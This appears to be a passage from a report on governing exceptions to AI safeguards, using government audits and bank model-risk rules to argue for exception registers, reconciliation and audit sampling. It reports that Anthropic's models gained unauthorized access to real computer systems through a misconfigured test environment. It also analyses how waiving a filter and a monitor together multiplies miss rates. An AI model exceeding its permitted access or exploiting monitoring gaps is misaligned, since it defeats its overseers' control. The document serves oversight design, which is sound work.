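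A plan can be listed as late even though the weakness has been fixed. In one IRS research division, 140 of 160 plans were late. After its first interview with the auditors, the division submitted evidence to close 25 plans. It may have hurried to fix those weaknesses, or it may have fixed them earlier and neglected the paperwork.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a larger backlog. DHS OIG's *Evaluation of DHS' Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2021* (2022), the inspector general's yearly review, found that 3,064 of the department's 11,705 open unclassified plans were past due in June 2021. Of these, 742 were more than a year overdue and 65 more than three years. The inspector general counted every open plan in the department's unclassified tracking system rather than a sample.

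DHS agreed with all three recommendations. An official said the department had diverted staff to deal with SolarWinds, a major hacking incident that was discovered in December 2020. This may account for many of the recent delays, but it cannot explain why 742 plans were more than a year overdue, because their deadlines had passed more than five months before the discovery.

More recent audits have found similar problems, though press accounts give few figures. *Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking* (Doyle, 2025) reports that inspectors found thousands of "known exploited vulnerabilities" on the Interior Department's systems. Attackers already use these flaws, and the government gives them the highest priority for repair. *IRS Security Lapses Could Put Tax Data At Risk, TIGTA Says* (Farrell, 2025), published the same month, reports that the IRS had again missed deadlines for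 fixing vulnerabilities.

### Systems that outlive their authorization

Expired authorizations at DHS have fallen substantially, but the reported totals are approximate, since even the department's own inspector general has miscounted them. DHS OIG's *Evaluation of DHS' Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2015* (2016) found 220 systems running on expired authorizations, after the first version of the report had counted 136. The correction changed the unclassified count for all eleven parts of the department that it listed. The count for FEMA, the disaster agency, rose from 25 to 111, while the airport security agency's fell from ten to zero.

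Of the 220 systems, 203 were unclassified. A year later, DHS OIG (2017) counted 79 unclassified systems with expired authorizations, and a later DHS OIG evaluation found 64 systems without valid authorizations. A senior official's July 2015 order may have helped. It gave every part of the department 30 days to update the authorizations of its most valuable systems and 95% of the rest.

Anyone who could not comply with that order, which also covered other security measures, had to send a letter accepting the risk. By the end of September, ten parts of the department had sent one, including the inspector general's office. The letters were more than a formality because they had to include plans for catching up. But ten organizations accepted the risk within about two months, so it is doubtful that anyone weighed each case very carefully.

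Progress later slowed. DHS had 81 unclassified systems without a current authorization in 2019, 75 in 2020 and 56 in 2021. The 2019 figure includes 21 systems from a part of the department that dropped out of the count in 2020. Without those systems, the number rose from 60 to 75 before falling to 56.

The most detailed evidence of how temporary approvals become permanent comes from Australia's Department of Defence. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the department's system authorizations in 2024 after senators raised concerns about them. In the department's register, 47% of systems were listed as "Expired" or "No accreditation".

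That figure comes from a register that covered only about 5% of the department's known information systems. For 85% of the systems in the two categories, nobody had recorded whether they were still in use, so some may have been switched off years ago. But 30% of the systems marked "Active" had also passed their expiry date. The lapsed systems included the register itself, whose authorization had expired in March 2023. The department was still working on a new one 17 months later.

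ANAO also studied five systems in depth. Three of them kept running during gaps between authorizations. The Navy's system went almost six months without an authorization, the Army's more than eight months and the Air Force's nearly two years.

The Air Force system also received four provisional authorizations in a row. In early 2018 the department's security assessors advised against approving its riskiest component because they had no evidence that anyone had certified it, and the approving official agreed. A month later the official approved the full system after receiving a new brief, which added a section on how operations would suffer without it. The risk rating for running the full system had dropped from "significant" to "moderate", although the evidence of certification was still missing.

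In the Navy's case, an end date did force a new decision. In January 2021, the department approved the system for three months on condition that the Navy supply a full set of security documents. In October, the approving official read that the system had "fulfilled all" of the recommendations and approved it for three more years. The statement was wrong, because some of the documents did not exist. The vaccine laboratory's executive could make the same mistake by relying on an account manager's word that the log reviews were taking place.

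The department agreed to all eight of the audit's recommendations.

### Risks that somebody signed for

A few audits have looked directly at accepted risks. IRS policy allows an official to make a "risk-based decision" to leave a weakness in place only if the IRS cannot meet the relevant rule for technical or operational reasons, or if meeting it would not be cost-effective. The decision expires after a year. As written, this procedure is stricter than any that AI developers have published for their exemptions.

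For *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based Decisions* (2014), TIGTA asked the responsible officials for evidence behind recent decisions on moderate and high risks. Only one official supplied cost estimates or technical considerations. On one platform, an official had accepted the absence of 27 security controls, including the ability to detect unauthorized changes to software. Senior security executives told the auditors they were briefed on every decision but did not know why officials had made those decisions or what the alternatives would have cost.

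The IRS agreed to record its reasons. TIGTA had also recommended checking the decisions every quarter, but the IRS promised to check them every six months instead.

In *Information Technology Risks Are Identified, Assessed, and Reported* (2019), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration tested five forms on which IRS technology managers had accepted a risk. All five had the proper approvals, but none had received the quarterly review that IRS guidelines required. The auditors then checked all 20 such forms and found that 19 had missed their reviews. For 16 of them, the first reassessment took place, or was due, a year or more after the IRS had accepted the risk.

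This finding is probably the most relevant to AI developers because it concerns risks that managers had knowingly accepted. It covers every form of that type in the technology division, but there were only 20. It does not show that any of the 19 risks had become unacceptable. The office responsible for the reviews had let teams choose their own dates, and most chose distant ones. The IRS agreed to change the process.

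US embassies and other State Department posts need a waiver or an exception when a building falls short of security standards, for example because it stands too close to the street. NDTV reported that the department had more than 1,000 of these on file in August 2011, some dating back to 1987. The responsible bureau did not regularly check which ones were still active. A few years later, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that nobody systematically tracked them and that the department had no process for reviewing them when the threat changed.

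State Department OIG's *Review of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Physical Security Waivers and Exceptions Processes* (2024) found that the average approval time fell from 416 working days in 2018 to 66 in 2023. But the bureau still had no formal way to verify that posts had put the promised compensating controls in place. Staff in Washington found out only if the post told them or a colleague happened to visit. The bureau agreed with the inspectors and expected to have a system for checking by January 2025.

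The bureau had set targets for how quickly it processed requests, and it got faster. An AI developer could easily do the same, since customers complain about slow approvals but rarely about missing log reviews. The developer should therefore also set a target for how soon someone confirms that each compensating control works.

An existing control may not cover everything it should. Cyber Daily reports that auditors found the department that runs Australia's parliament "relying on compensating controls without adequate coverage of all systems".

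Some departures from the rules never reach the exception process. The State Department inspectors looked at past inspections that had produced at least 14 recommendations about physical security flaws, and could not find an approved exception for any of them. Bureau staff explained that posts could choose whether to request one if the department planned to fix the building later, but the written rules did not give posts that choice. Nobody had formally accepted the risk in the meantime. GAO's *Diplomatic Security* had found a similar gap in 2015, when more than half of the diplomatic residences it reviewed fell short of the standards and had no exception.

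TIGTA (2024) found mostly good results when it rechecked 20 fixes that the IRS had marked as closed. The IRS had fully carried out 19 of them. Sixteen of those worked, one failed, and the auditors could not test the other two. The failed fix involved outdated software running on the IRS network with no record that anyone had accepted the risk.

### Why temporary arrangements stay

Auditors often find that nobody is clearly responsible for ending an exception. In the Australian register, 26% of systems had no recorded owner and 69% had no recorded approving official. Staff losses make this worse. The IRS team that oversees repair plans shrank from 16 people in 2016 to eight in 2022, leaving about 225 active plans per person. Team members told TIGTA that they could do only basic oversight.

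Agencies tend to give lack of money as the reason. IRS managers said they could not hire the technical staff they needed and had too little funding for maintenance. This is probably true, but the agencies often did not know what the repairs would cost, which makes it hard for managers to request a budget for them. DHS tells its staff to enter a nominal $50 when they cannot estimate the cost of a repair. Of the 3,064 overdue plans, 1,222 had an estimate below $50.

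Differences within the IRS suggest that organization matters too. The research division, where 140 of 160 plans were late, had no procedure of its own for handling them and the equivalent of one and a half employees working on the technical problems. A team that ran another group of systems, where 40 of 135 plans were late, had recently hired two full-time employees, brought in two part-time contractors and written a procedure. TIGTA noted that the units with the highest shares of late plans had no internal process. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the procedure from that of the extra staff, and the division and the team may have had different kinds of weaknesses.

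Often nothing happens when a deadline passes. MeriTalk reports that the IRS had between 494 and 5,976 known exploited vulnerabilities past their repair deadline in late 2022. Under the rules, the IRS should have isolated the affected machines or removed them from its network, but it did not do so consistently. In Australia, the Navy put six of seven audited capabilities into operation before anyone had authorized their computer systems. Three of the Navy's audit reports said the missing authorizations should not delay putting the capabilities into operation.

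The Navy's choice is understandable, because the only penalty available was to keep a military capability out of service. Such a drastic penalty is hard to use, so people learn to ignore the deadline. Restoring the biology filter for one laboratory is much milder, so an AI developer can realistically do it.

Poor records make these problems harder to correct. Only 49% of the systems in the Australian register had an expiry date, so software could not enforce one for the rest. A few had dates more than 75 years in the future. Until March 2023, the IRS also had no formal way to refer incomplete or overdue plans to more senior managers.

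### What the counts cannot show

None of these audits reports what share of exceptions ended on time. Most of them instead look at a list of open items on a single day. Such a list makes an agency look worse than it is, because items that close promptly disappear from it while the others pile up. (Repeated renewals inflate the number of exceptions in force for the same reason.)

Suppose an agency grants 1,000 six-month exceptions a year. It ends 95% of them on time and never ends the other 5%. After five years, 725 exceptions are open and 225 of them are overdue. An auditor who sees only the open exceptions would report that 31% are overdue. After ten years the figure would be 49%, even though the agency still ends 95% of its exceptions on time.

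At DHS, 26% of open plans were overdue. The department could have met most of its deadlines or missed many by a few months, and this figure is consistent with either. The other figures also have gaps.

| Audit | Finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, 2023 | 453 of 4,370 recent repair plans late | How many finished repairs also missed their date |
| DHS OIG, 2022 | 3,064 of 11,705 open repair plans overdue | How many plans closed on time |
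| DHS OIG, 2022 | 56 of 568 systems without a current authorization | How long each had gone without one |
| ANAO, 2024 | 47% of registered systems expired or unaccredited | How many were still running, and the state of the unregistered 95% |
| TIGTA, 2019 | 19 of 20 accepted risks not reviewed on time | Whether the risks were still acceptable |

Auditors also tend to look where they expect trouble. TIGTA picked more significant risks for most of its 2019 samples, and the Australian audit followed complaints in parliament. The yearly security reviews are less affected because the law requires them at every federal agency, but the auditors still choose which systems to test.

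Agencies sometimes dispute the findings. MeriTalk reports that in July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs rejected all 19 recommendations from its latest security audit, calling the audit "a snapshot in time" that overlooked work already under way. This is a fair objection to a single year's results, but it is less convincing here because the same accounting firm found similar weaknesses in 2019. The auditors did close six earlier recommendations because of improvements. The published account does not give the number of exceptions or late repairs, so the audit cannot help estimate how many exceptions become permanent.

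The figures for late repairs probably overstate how often an AI filter exemption would outlast its term, because an agency needs money and engineers to replace an old system, while a developer can end an exemption by changing a setting. The missed reviews of accepted risks are a better guide, since reviews take little more than staff time and the IRS still failed to carry them out.

Every count also leaves out exceptions that nobody recorded. An auditor working from Anthropic's list of vetted customers would not have found the contractors who had no biology filter for eleven months.

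To learn how many exceptions become permanent, a developer should track all the exceptions it grants in one quarter until they end. It could then report how many ended on time, how many ended late, how many the signers renewed, and how many stopped being exceptions because the developer amended the rule. A government agency could do the same with its existing records if they include the dates.

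## Keeping a register and checking it against live settings

An exception register is a developer's central list of exceptions. If it is accurate, the executive who decides on the vaccine laboratory's request can quickly see which other safeguards the developer has lifted for the laboratory. Nobody could have used the Australian defence department's register for such a check, because it left out most of the department's systems.

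### What an entry contains

Microsoft's *exemption structure* describes how Azure customers can record exemptions from the rules they set for their own systems. In Microsoft's example, a system due for deletion is exempt from two rules. The record lists the requester, the approver, the approval date, a ticket number and an end date five months after approval. It also categorizes the exemption as "mitigated" if another measure meets the rule's purpose, or "waiver" if the organization temporarily accepts that the system breaks the rule. AI developers should copy this category because it requires the signer to state whether the compensating controls are equivalent or the company is accepting extra risk.

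Azure uses the exemption record itself to decide whether a rule applies, and stops applying the exemption after its end date, so nobody has to keep a separate list consistent with the live settings. But the fields for the requester, the approver and the end date are all optional, so an exemption can last indefinitely without naming who approved it. A developer's software should reject entries that leave any of these fields blank.

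The laboratory's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard and action lifted | Biology filter, blocking only |
| Scope | 200 named users, one account, one model |
| Requester, reviewer, signer | Account manager, biosecurity specialist, executive for biological misuse |
| Risk owner | The same executive |
| Category | Risk accepted |
| Safeguards it relies on | Logging, daily review, a key that works only from the laboratory's network |
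| What ends it early | Leaked key, missed review, change of purpose |
| Start and end | 1 January to 30 June |
| Need | A number shared by every request for this vaccine project |
| Live setting | The setting's identifier in the filter's configuration |

If another department later proposes to stop logging the laboratory's traffic, software can search the register's "safeguards relied on" field and alert the executive. The need number stops people from presenting a renewal as a new request.

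A developer should keep register entries after the exceptions end. Microsoft preserves expired exemptions but lets customers delete them, and an exemption disappears if someone removes the system it covers. Kyverno's *Expiration for PolicyExceptions*, a sample rule for a tool that enforces policies on software clusters, deletes each exception after four hours. That restores the safeguard reliably, but a developer that keeps no other copy can't later count how often an exception was renewed.

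To create an exemption on Azure, a person needs one permission over the system and another over the rule, so a team that controls only its own system cannot exempt itself. CSF Tools' *CM*, which reproduces NIST's controls on system settings, more broadly requires organizations to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who may change a system. At an AI developer, the account manager could draft the entry, the executive would approve it from their own login, and software would then create the setting. Nobody should be able to overwrite an approved entry. A correction should create a new version with a name and a date.

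### Two exceptions on the same traffic

If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a monitor independently misses 10%, together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

Now suppose the laboratory asks one department to lift the filter and another to turn off the monitor. The first signer assumes the monitor is running and expects the miss rate to rise 20-fold, to 10%. The second assumes the filter is running and expects a tenfold rise, to 5%. Once both have signed, both safeguards are off and the miss rate is 100%. That is 200 times the original rate, although neither signer approved more than a 20-fold increase.

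Assuming that the two safeguards fail independently is optimistic, because a request that looks like ordinary vaccine research may get past both. The table shows the effect if the monitor misses a larger share of the requests that the filter misses, while each safeguard's overall miss rate stays the same.

| Share of the filter's misses that the monitor also misses | Both on | Filter waived | Monitor waived | Both waived | Increase from waiving both |
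|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 200-fold |
| 40% | 2% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 50-fold |
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 20-fold |

Correlation between the safeguards raises the miss rate before a waiver but not after it. The increase is smaller in the bottom row only because the two safeguards together missed ten times as many harmful requests to begin with. Signers should therefore look at the miss rate after the waiver as well as the increase. The monitor in the bottom row would still catch 90% of harmful requests if someone waived the filter, though it looks useless because waiving it changes nothing while the filter is on.

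A shared fault has a similar effect. If a wrong setting disables both safeguards on 1% of traffic, the overall miss rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, even if the safeguards fail independently on the rest.

Real figures on overlap are scarce. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't give the joint miss rate, because they exclude the conversations the classifier missed. The paper also reports, without giving a rate, that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the misses do not overlap completely.

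A developer could measure the overlap by sending both safeguards 1,000 requests it knows to be harmful. About 5 should get past both if the safeguards fail independently, and about 20 if the monitor misses 40% of what the filter misses. A hundred requests would be too few, since even in the 40% case there is a 13% chance that none would get past both.

Before anyone signs an exception, the software should list the safeguards that would remain on the traffic that exception covers if every open and pending exception took effect. This is difficult because one exception may name an account while another covers every customer whose contract forbids storage, so the software has to translate both into lists of accounts to find the overlap.

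### Matching the register to live settings

Even if software creates the live settings from the register's entries, an engineer with administrator access can usually change a setting directly. Reconciliation, the regular comparison of the register with the live settings, is meant to find such changes.

Checking a register against live settings starts with a list of every channel that reaches a model. CISA's *BOD 25-01*, a directive from the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires federal agencies to list their cloud accounts and update the list every year. CISA uses the list to check that reports arrive for every account. An AI developer should build its own list from computing bills or network records instead of asking each team, because a team that has forgotten about a contractor platform will not report it.

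Next, the developer exports the live settings from the systems that enforce them. Tools that can do this already exist for cloud rules. Chef's *azure policy exemptions* describes one that retrieves Azure exemptions, including who created each one, who last changed it and when.

The developer then matches settings to entries by identifier and compares the details. Suppose the register has 120 open entries, the export has 131 settings, and 112 of them match. The totals differ by only 11, but there are 27 findings: 19 settings without an entry and 8 entries without a setting. An auditor who starts from the register can find the 8 but not the 19. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, similarly distinguishes recorded transactions that never happened from real ones that nobody recorded.

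If a setting has no entry in the register, a safeguard is off and nobody is on record as accepting the risk. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have been a finding of this kind if the export covered those platforms.

A register entry with no matching live setting is often harmless. The laboratory may have finished early, or it may still be waiting for someone to carry out the decision. But the exemption may also be active through a setting that the export missed, which a test request from the laboratory's account would show. In Azure, customers can also create an exemption in advance for a system that will come under the rule only after it is moved.

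A register entry and its matching live setting can still differ in scope, for example if the entry covers 200 users and the setting covers 2,000. Their dates are also worth comparing, because a setting older than its approval means somebody lifted the safeguard before getting permission.

NIST's guidance, as reproduced by STIG Viewer, suggests responding to unauthorized changes by alerting staff, restoring the approved setting or, in extreme cases, halting the system. If a biology filter is missing without an approved exception, the system should restore it automatically. Anyone who still needs the exemption can then file a request dated that day, since a backdated entry would erase the finding that the filter was removed without approval.

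CISA provides a tool that compares an agency's live settings with the required ones. An agency can set the tool to omit a rule, with a reason and an optional time limit, if its own risk process has approved the omission. CISA warns that omissions can create blind spots. An agency can also mark an account as out of scope, which removes it from the compliance figures. This can be justified, for example when an account is temporarily offline, but it also makes reclassification easy. A developer's tool should keep testing exempted safeguards and label the failures as expected, and each report should list everything out of scope.

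Somebody also has to act on the findings. Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the tasks on which its models practice, and found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. A second person should therefore recheck a sample of dismissed findings. In spring 2026 the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. A developer that checks its register against live settings for the first time should probably expect plenty of findings too, although flawed training tasks are not the same as safeguard exceptions.

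### Sending test requests

Records and settings can agree even when the safeguard does not work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment and left the connection open. Anthropic says it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defense. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model probe the environment for weaknesses under close supervision.

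Harmless test requests can catch such faults in a filter, and the register lists the expected result for each account. If the laboratory's account gets a refusal, for example, the exemption isn't working. The test should also confirm that a record appears in the log and that an alert reaches a reviewer.

The test account must have the same settings as ordinary accounts on that channel. Being on a list of internal testers may let an account skip the filter or pass a check that real users would fail.

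One request per channel may not be enough, because a fault can affect only some of the servers. If one server in ten lacks the filter, a single test misses the fault 90% of the time, while 29 tests on randomly chosen servers will all miss it less than 5% of the time. These tests show only whether the filter is connected. The developer needs more realistic examples to measure how well it recognizes disguised requests.

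### Indicators and how people game them

A few figures calculated from the register can tell managers where to look.

| Indicator | Formula | Fault it may reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in force | Exceptions whose live setting is still on | A badly drawn rule, or exceptions that never end | Merge ten exceptions into one broad one |
| Median age | Middle value of today's date minus the first approval date | Temporary arrangements that have become permanent | Close an old exception and reopen it as new |
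| Share past the end date | (Overdue + undated) ÷ number in force | End dates that nobody enforces | Set dates years ahead |
| Renewals per exception | Renewals of all exceptions in force ÷ number in force | Renewal by habit | Grant longer terms |
| Refusal rate | Refused ÷ (refused + approved) | Approval as a formality | Invite hopeless requests and refuse them |
| Concentration by team | Largest team's exceptions ÷ number in force | A team that avoids the rules, or a rule that doesn't fit its work | File requests under other teams' names |

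The register should show both the number of exceptions in force and the number of people they cover, since a single exception for 50,000 contractors matters more than fifty for small laboratories.

The median age of open exceptions can fall without anyone ending an old one. If a developer has 40 exceptions that are two years old and grants 50 new ones for a week each, the median drops from two years to less than a week. Also reporting the age of the oldest tenth would show that the old ones are still open.

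Renewals are easy to hide by lengthening the term. A four-year project needs seven renewals with six-month terms but only one with two-year terms.

The refusal rate leaves out withdrawn requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests the signers approve 80 and refuse 5, and applicants withdraw the other 15 after a reviewer objects. The refusal rate is about 6% (5 of the 85 decided requests), but the process stopped 20% of all requests, so withdrawals need a separate count.

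The concentration of exemptions also depends on the work each team does. The team that serves biologists will hold most of the exemptions from a biology filter, so it is useful to compare its share of those exemptions with its share of biology customers.

Exceptions can also distort a developer's overall compliance figures. Microsoft's *Exempt resources from recommendations* explains that when a customer marks a weakness as resolved by other means, the customer's security score goes up because the weakness no longer counts against it. In a simplified example, 80 of 100 systems pass a check, for a score of 80%. If the owner exempts ten of the failing systems, the score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, although no system has changed. A developer should also publish the figure with exempted systems counted as failures.

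### How an auditor would test the register

An auditor should first find out whether the register is complete. Software can compare every setting with the register and test every channel, so the auditor should use it for both and keep sampling for checks that need human judgment. Random sampling of accounts is a poor test of completeness because it can easily miss rare exemptions. If 3 accounts in 10,000 have an unrecorded exemption, a random sample of 59 accounts will miss all of them about 98% of the time.

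The auditor should also watch the export, or run it without notice, because a team that supplies its own list can clean it up beforehand. A review based only on documents cannot test live settings. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report.

Next, the auditor defines what counts as a deviation. For each entry, they could check whether an authorized person signed before the safeguard was removed, whether the setting matches the approved scope, whether the log reviews took place on time, and whether the filter was restored at the end. An entry that fails any of these checks is a deviation, and missing evidence should count as a failure. GAO is similarly cautious when it estimates how wrong a set of accounts could be, and treats every untested amount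 as completely overstated.

Suppose 20 of a register's 300 entries involve weight security, more than 1,000 people, or two waived safeguards on the same traffic. The auditor should check all 20, because one bad entry among them could matter more than all the other entries in the register.

The other 280 can be sampled at random. The auditor wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of them are deviations. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be about 0.95^n, so the auditor needs the smallest *n* that brings this down to 5% or less:

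n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

That means 59 entries, and 79 with the twenty important ones. (For a population as small as 280, an exact calculation gives 53, but the six extra checks cost little.)

If a sample of 59 entries shows no deviations, as many as a dozen of the register's 280 entries could still plausibly have them. If the sample shows one deviation, the upper limit on the deviation rate rises to about 7.8%, and the register fails the test.

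An auditor who expects to find a deviation should plan a larger sample from the start. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001, an earlier edition) bases the extent of such testing on how effective the auditor expects the controls to be and how many deviations they expect. To allow for one deviation and still conclude that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs 93 entries. Starting with 59 and adding 34 only after a deviation turns up gives the register two chances to pass, which raises the chance of wrongly passing a register with a 5% deviation rate from about 5% to 7.5%.

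## How banks use models before validation is complete

Banks also keep central lists for auditors to check, but the entries are models. In banking, a model is a method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks are normally supposed to validate an important model before they use it. A bank that can't wait faces much the same decision as an AI developer that wants to release a model before finishing a safety test.

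### How banks manage their models

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide which small businesses get loans. It first enters the model in its inventory. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance (SR 11-7), the entry should state the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, who is responsible for it, and when validation took place or is due. It should also list any exceptions to the bank's policy, so the inventory also serves as an exception register.

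The bank then ranks the model by importance. In the guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, the Federal Reserve bases this ranking on the model's purpose and on how much depends on it, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes. Ranking saves effort, but a team in a hurry may find it easier to argue that its model is unimportant than to request an exception.

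The bank then has the model validated, generally by people who did not build it and have no stake in the result. They check whether the model's design makes sense and whether the bank has implemented it correctly. They also back-test it, which means comparing its forecasts with what happened over a period that the developers did not use to build it. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default within a year and 6% did, the bank has to find out why.

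Banks continue to monitor a model once it is in use. Under the 2011 guidance, they were expected to review each model at least once a year and track how often staff overruled it. Frequent overrides often mean the model needs to be revised, just as frequent exceptions can mean a rule is badly written.

### The 2011 guidance on exceptions

SR 11-7 treated unfinished validation differently from validation that a bank could not do. If validation was unfinished, the staff who control model risk could grant a temporary exception, but the business unit that wanted the model could not. The staff's authority was subject to controls such as "timelines for completing validation work and limits on model use".

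Sometimes a bank can't validate a model because the data do not exist, for instance when the bank enters a new market. A deadline would be of little use because nobody can promise when the data will arrive. The guidance instead called for the bank to document the gap, report it to users and senior management, and reduce the uncertainty with compensating controls.

If validators finished their work and found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or use it only under very tight constraints until it had fixed them.

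AI developers should also distinguish between tests they haven't finished and questions they may never have enough data to answer. A developer that has run half of its planned tests for dangerous abilities can finish the rest by a set date. But it may never see enough real bioweapons attackers to learn how a filter performs against them, so it can't set a date for finding out.

### What changed in April 2026

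The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2. It issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on the subject.

Under the new text, validation generally comes before first use, but "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the relevant stakeholders and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

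| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for early use | Temporary exception, or validation not feasible | Circumstances such as an urgent business need |
| Who grants it | Staff who control model risk | Not specified |
| Deadline for validation | Expected for temporary exceptions | None |
| Who hears about it | Users and senior management, if validation is not feasible | Relevant stakeholders |
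| Controls | Limits on use, compensating controls | Limits on use or closer monitoring, for example |
| Record | Inventory lists exceptions and validation dates | Documentation can help track exceptions |

The lack of a deadline for validation is the most important change. A bank could use a model for three years without validating it and still follow the guidance, provided it keeps monitoring the model and telling people about its limitations. If a bank puts two unvalidated models into use each month and takes six months to validate each one, it will have about 12 unvalidated models in use at any time. If validation takes three years, it will have about 72.

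The new guidance also doesn't define "urgent business need", and nothing in it prevents a bank from calling a launch urgent because its staff started validation late. The payment card industry's standards council, by contrast, doesn't accept poor planning as a reason for an exception.

Without a deadline, nobody has to ask why validation is still unfinished. But validators who must finish by a certain day may approve a model that is not ready, and a short delay may matter little for a model with a small role. A bank can address these reasonable concerns by letting someone senior extend the deadline, with a written reason.

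The new guidance is also a weaker tool for supervisors because it is not enforceable, and the agencies promise that ignoring it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model risk management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice, so an examiner who finds an unvalidated model has to show more than a departure from the guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, wants regulators to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks.

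### Generative AI in US banks

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must choose controls for these systems under their general risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves.

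In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, but they appear not to have done so by early December. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the banking agencies.

Meanwhile, on 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI. (An executive order had introduced "super intelligence" as the term for AI.) The OCC suggests ranking AI systems by what could go wrong instead of by how advanced they are. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

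Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Still, it lists several practices that would help with exceptions. Before deploying a system, a bank may document the circumstances that would require suspending it. Its internal reports may include exceptions to controls, and its monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring for rare events is the hardest of these practices, including for a developer with a biology filter.

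### The Bank of England's approach

British rules are closer to the 2011 guidance. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Unlike the American guidance, it covers models whatever technology they use.

The Bank of England's consultation draft, *Model risk management principle for banks* (2022), proposed that banks use a model under an exception only temporarily, adjust its results to allow for its weaknesses, and obtain senior management's support. Banks should also set in advance the maximum shortfall from expected performance they would tolerate. Exceeding that limit would trigger controls such as more frequent monitoring or the use of an alternative model.

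After consultation, the Bank of England made this part of the statement less prescriptive. The draft is therefore more useful to an AI developer as a source of ideas than as a description of what British banks must do. The Bank had also updated the statement by August 2026, so other details may have changed.

A developer could copy two other provisions of the Bank of England's 2023 statement. Whoever approves a model should make sure that the bank carries out the fixes its validators recommend, so an approver who signs with conditions remains responsible for seeing that they are met. Banks should also consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model itself is flawed. Similarly, if the vaccine laboratory's exemption came up for a third renewal with the same explanation, the developer could consider whether the filter is flawed.

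The American and British supervisors do not appear to have published figures on how many models banks use before validation, or how long they use them. The best public evidence of what can go wrong comes from one bank.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. One trader's positions were so large that competitors called him the London Whale. A JPMorgan task force published the bank's own account in January 2013. Two months later, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much more critical one, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

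JPMorgan limited its trading risk partly through value-at-risk, or VaR. At the 95% level the bank used, a day's losses should exceed the VaR figure on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row, mainly because of the Chief Investment Office. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved an increase to $140 million that would expire on 31 January.

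This was a decent exception in form, with senior signers, a specific limit and a short term. But the request also described to the signers a forthcoming VaR model that would reduce the investment office's figure by an estimated 44%, so the office could get back under the ordinary limit without selling anything.

The bank's model reviewers approved the new model at the end of January. They knew that staff had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets, and they attached action items to their approval, including automating the process. They also required only limited back-testing. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook such flaws. Nobody made sure that the office completed the action items.

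The Federal Reserve and the OCC had warned less than a year earlier, in SR 11-7, that spreadsheets and similar tools built by users are "particularly prone to model risk".

When the new model took over, the investment office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not become any safer. A spreadsheet error may have contributed. When calculating how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved every result. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, it gave about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%. The task force could not tell how much of the fall in VaR came from this error, since the new method was expected to produce lower figures anyway.

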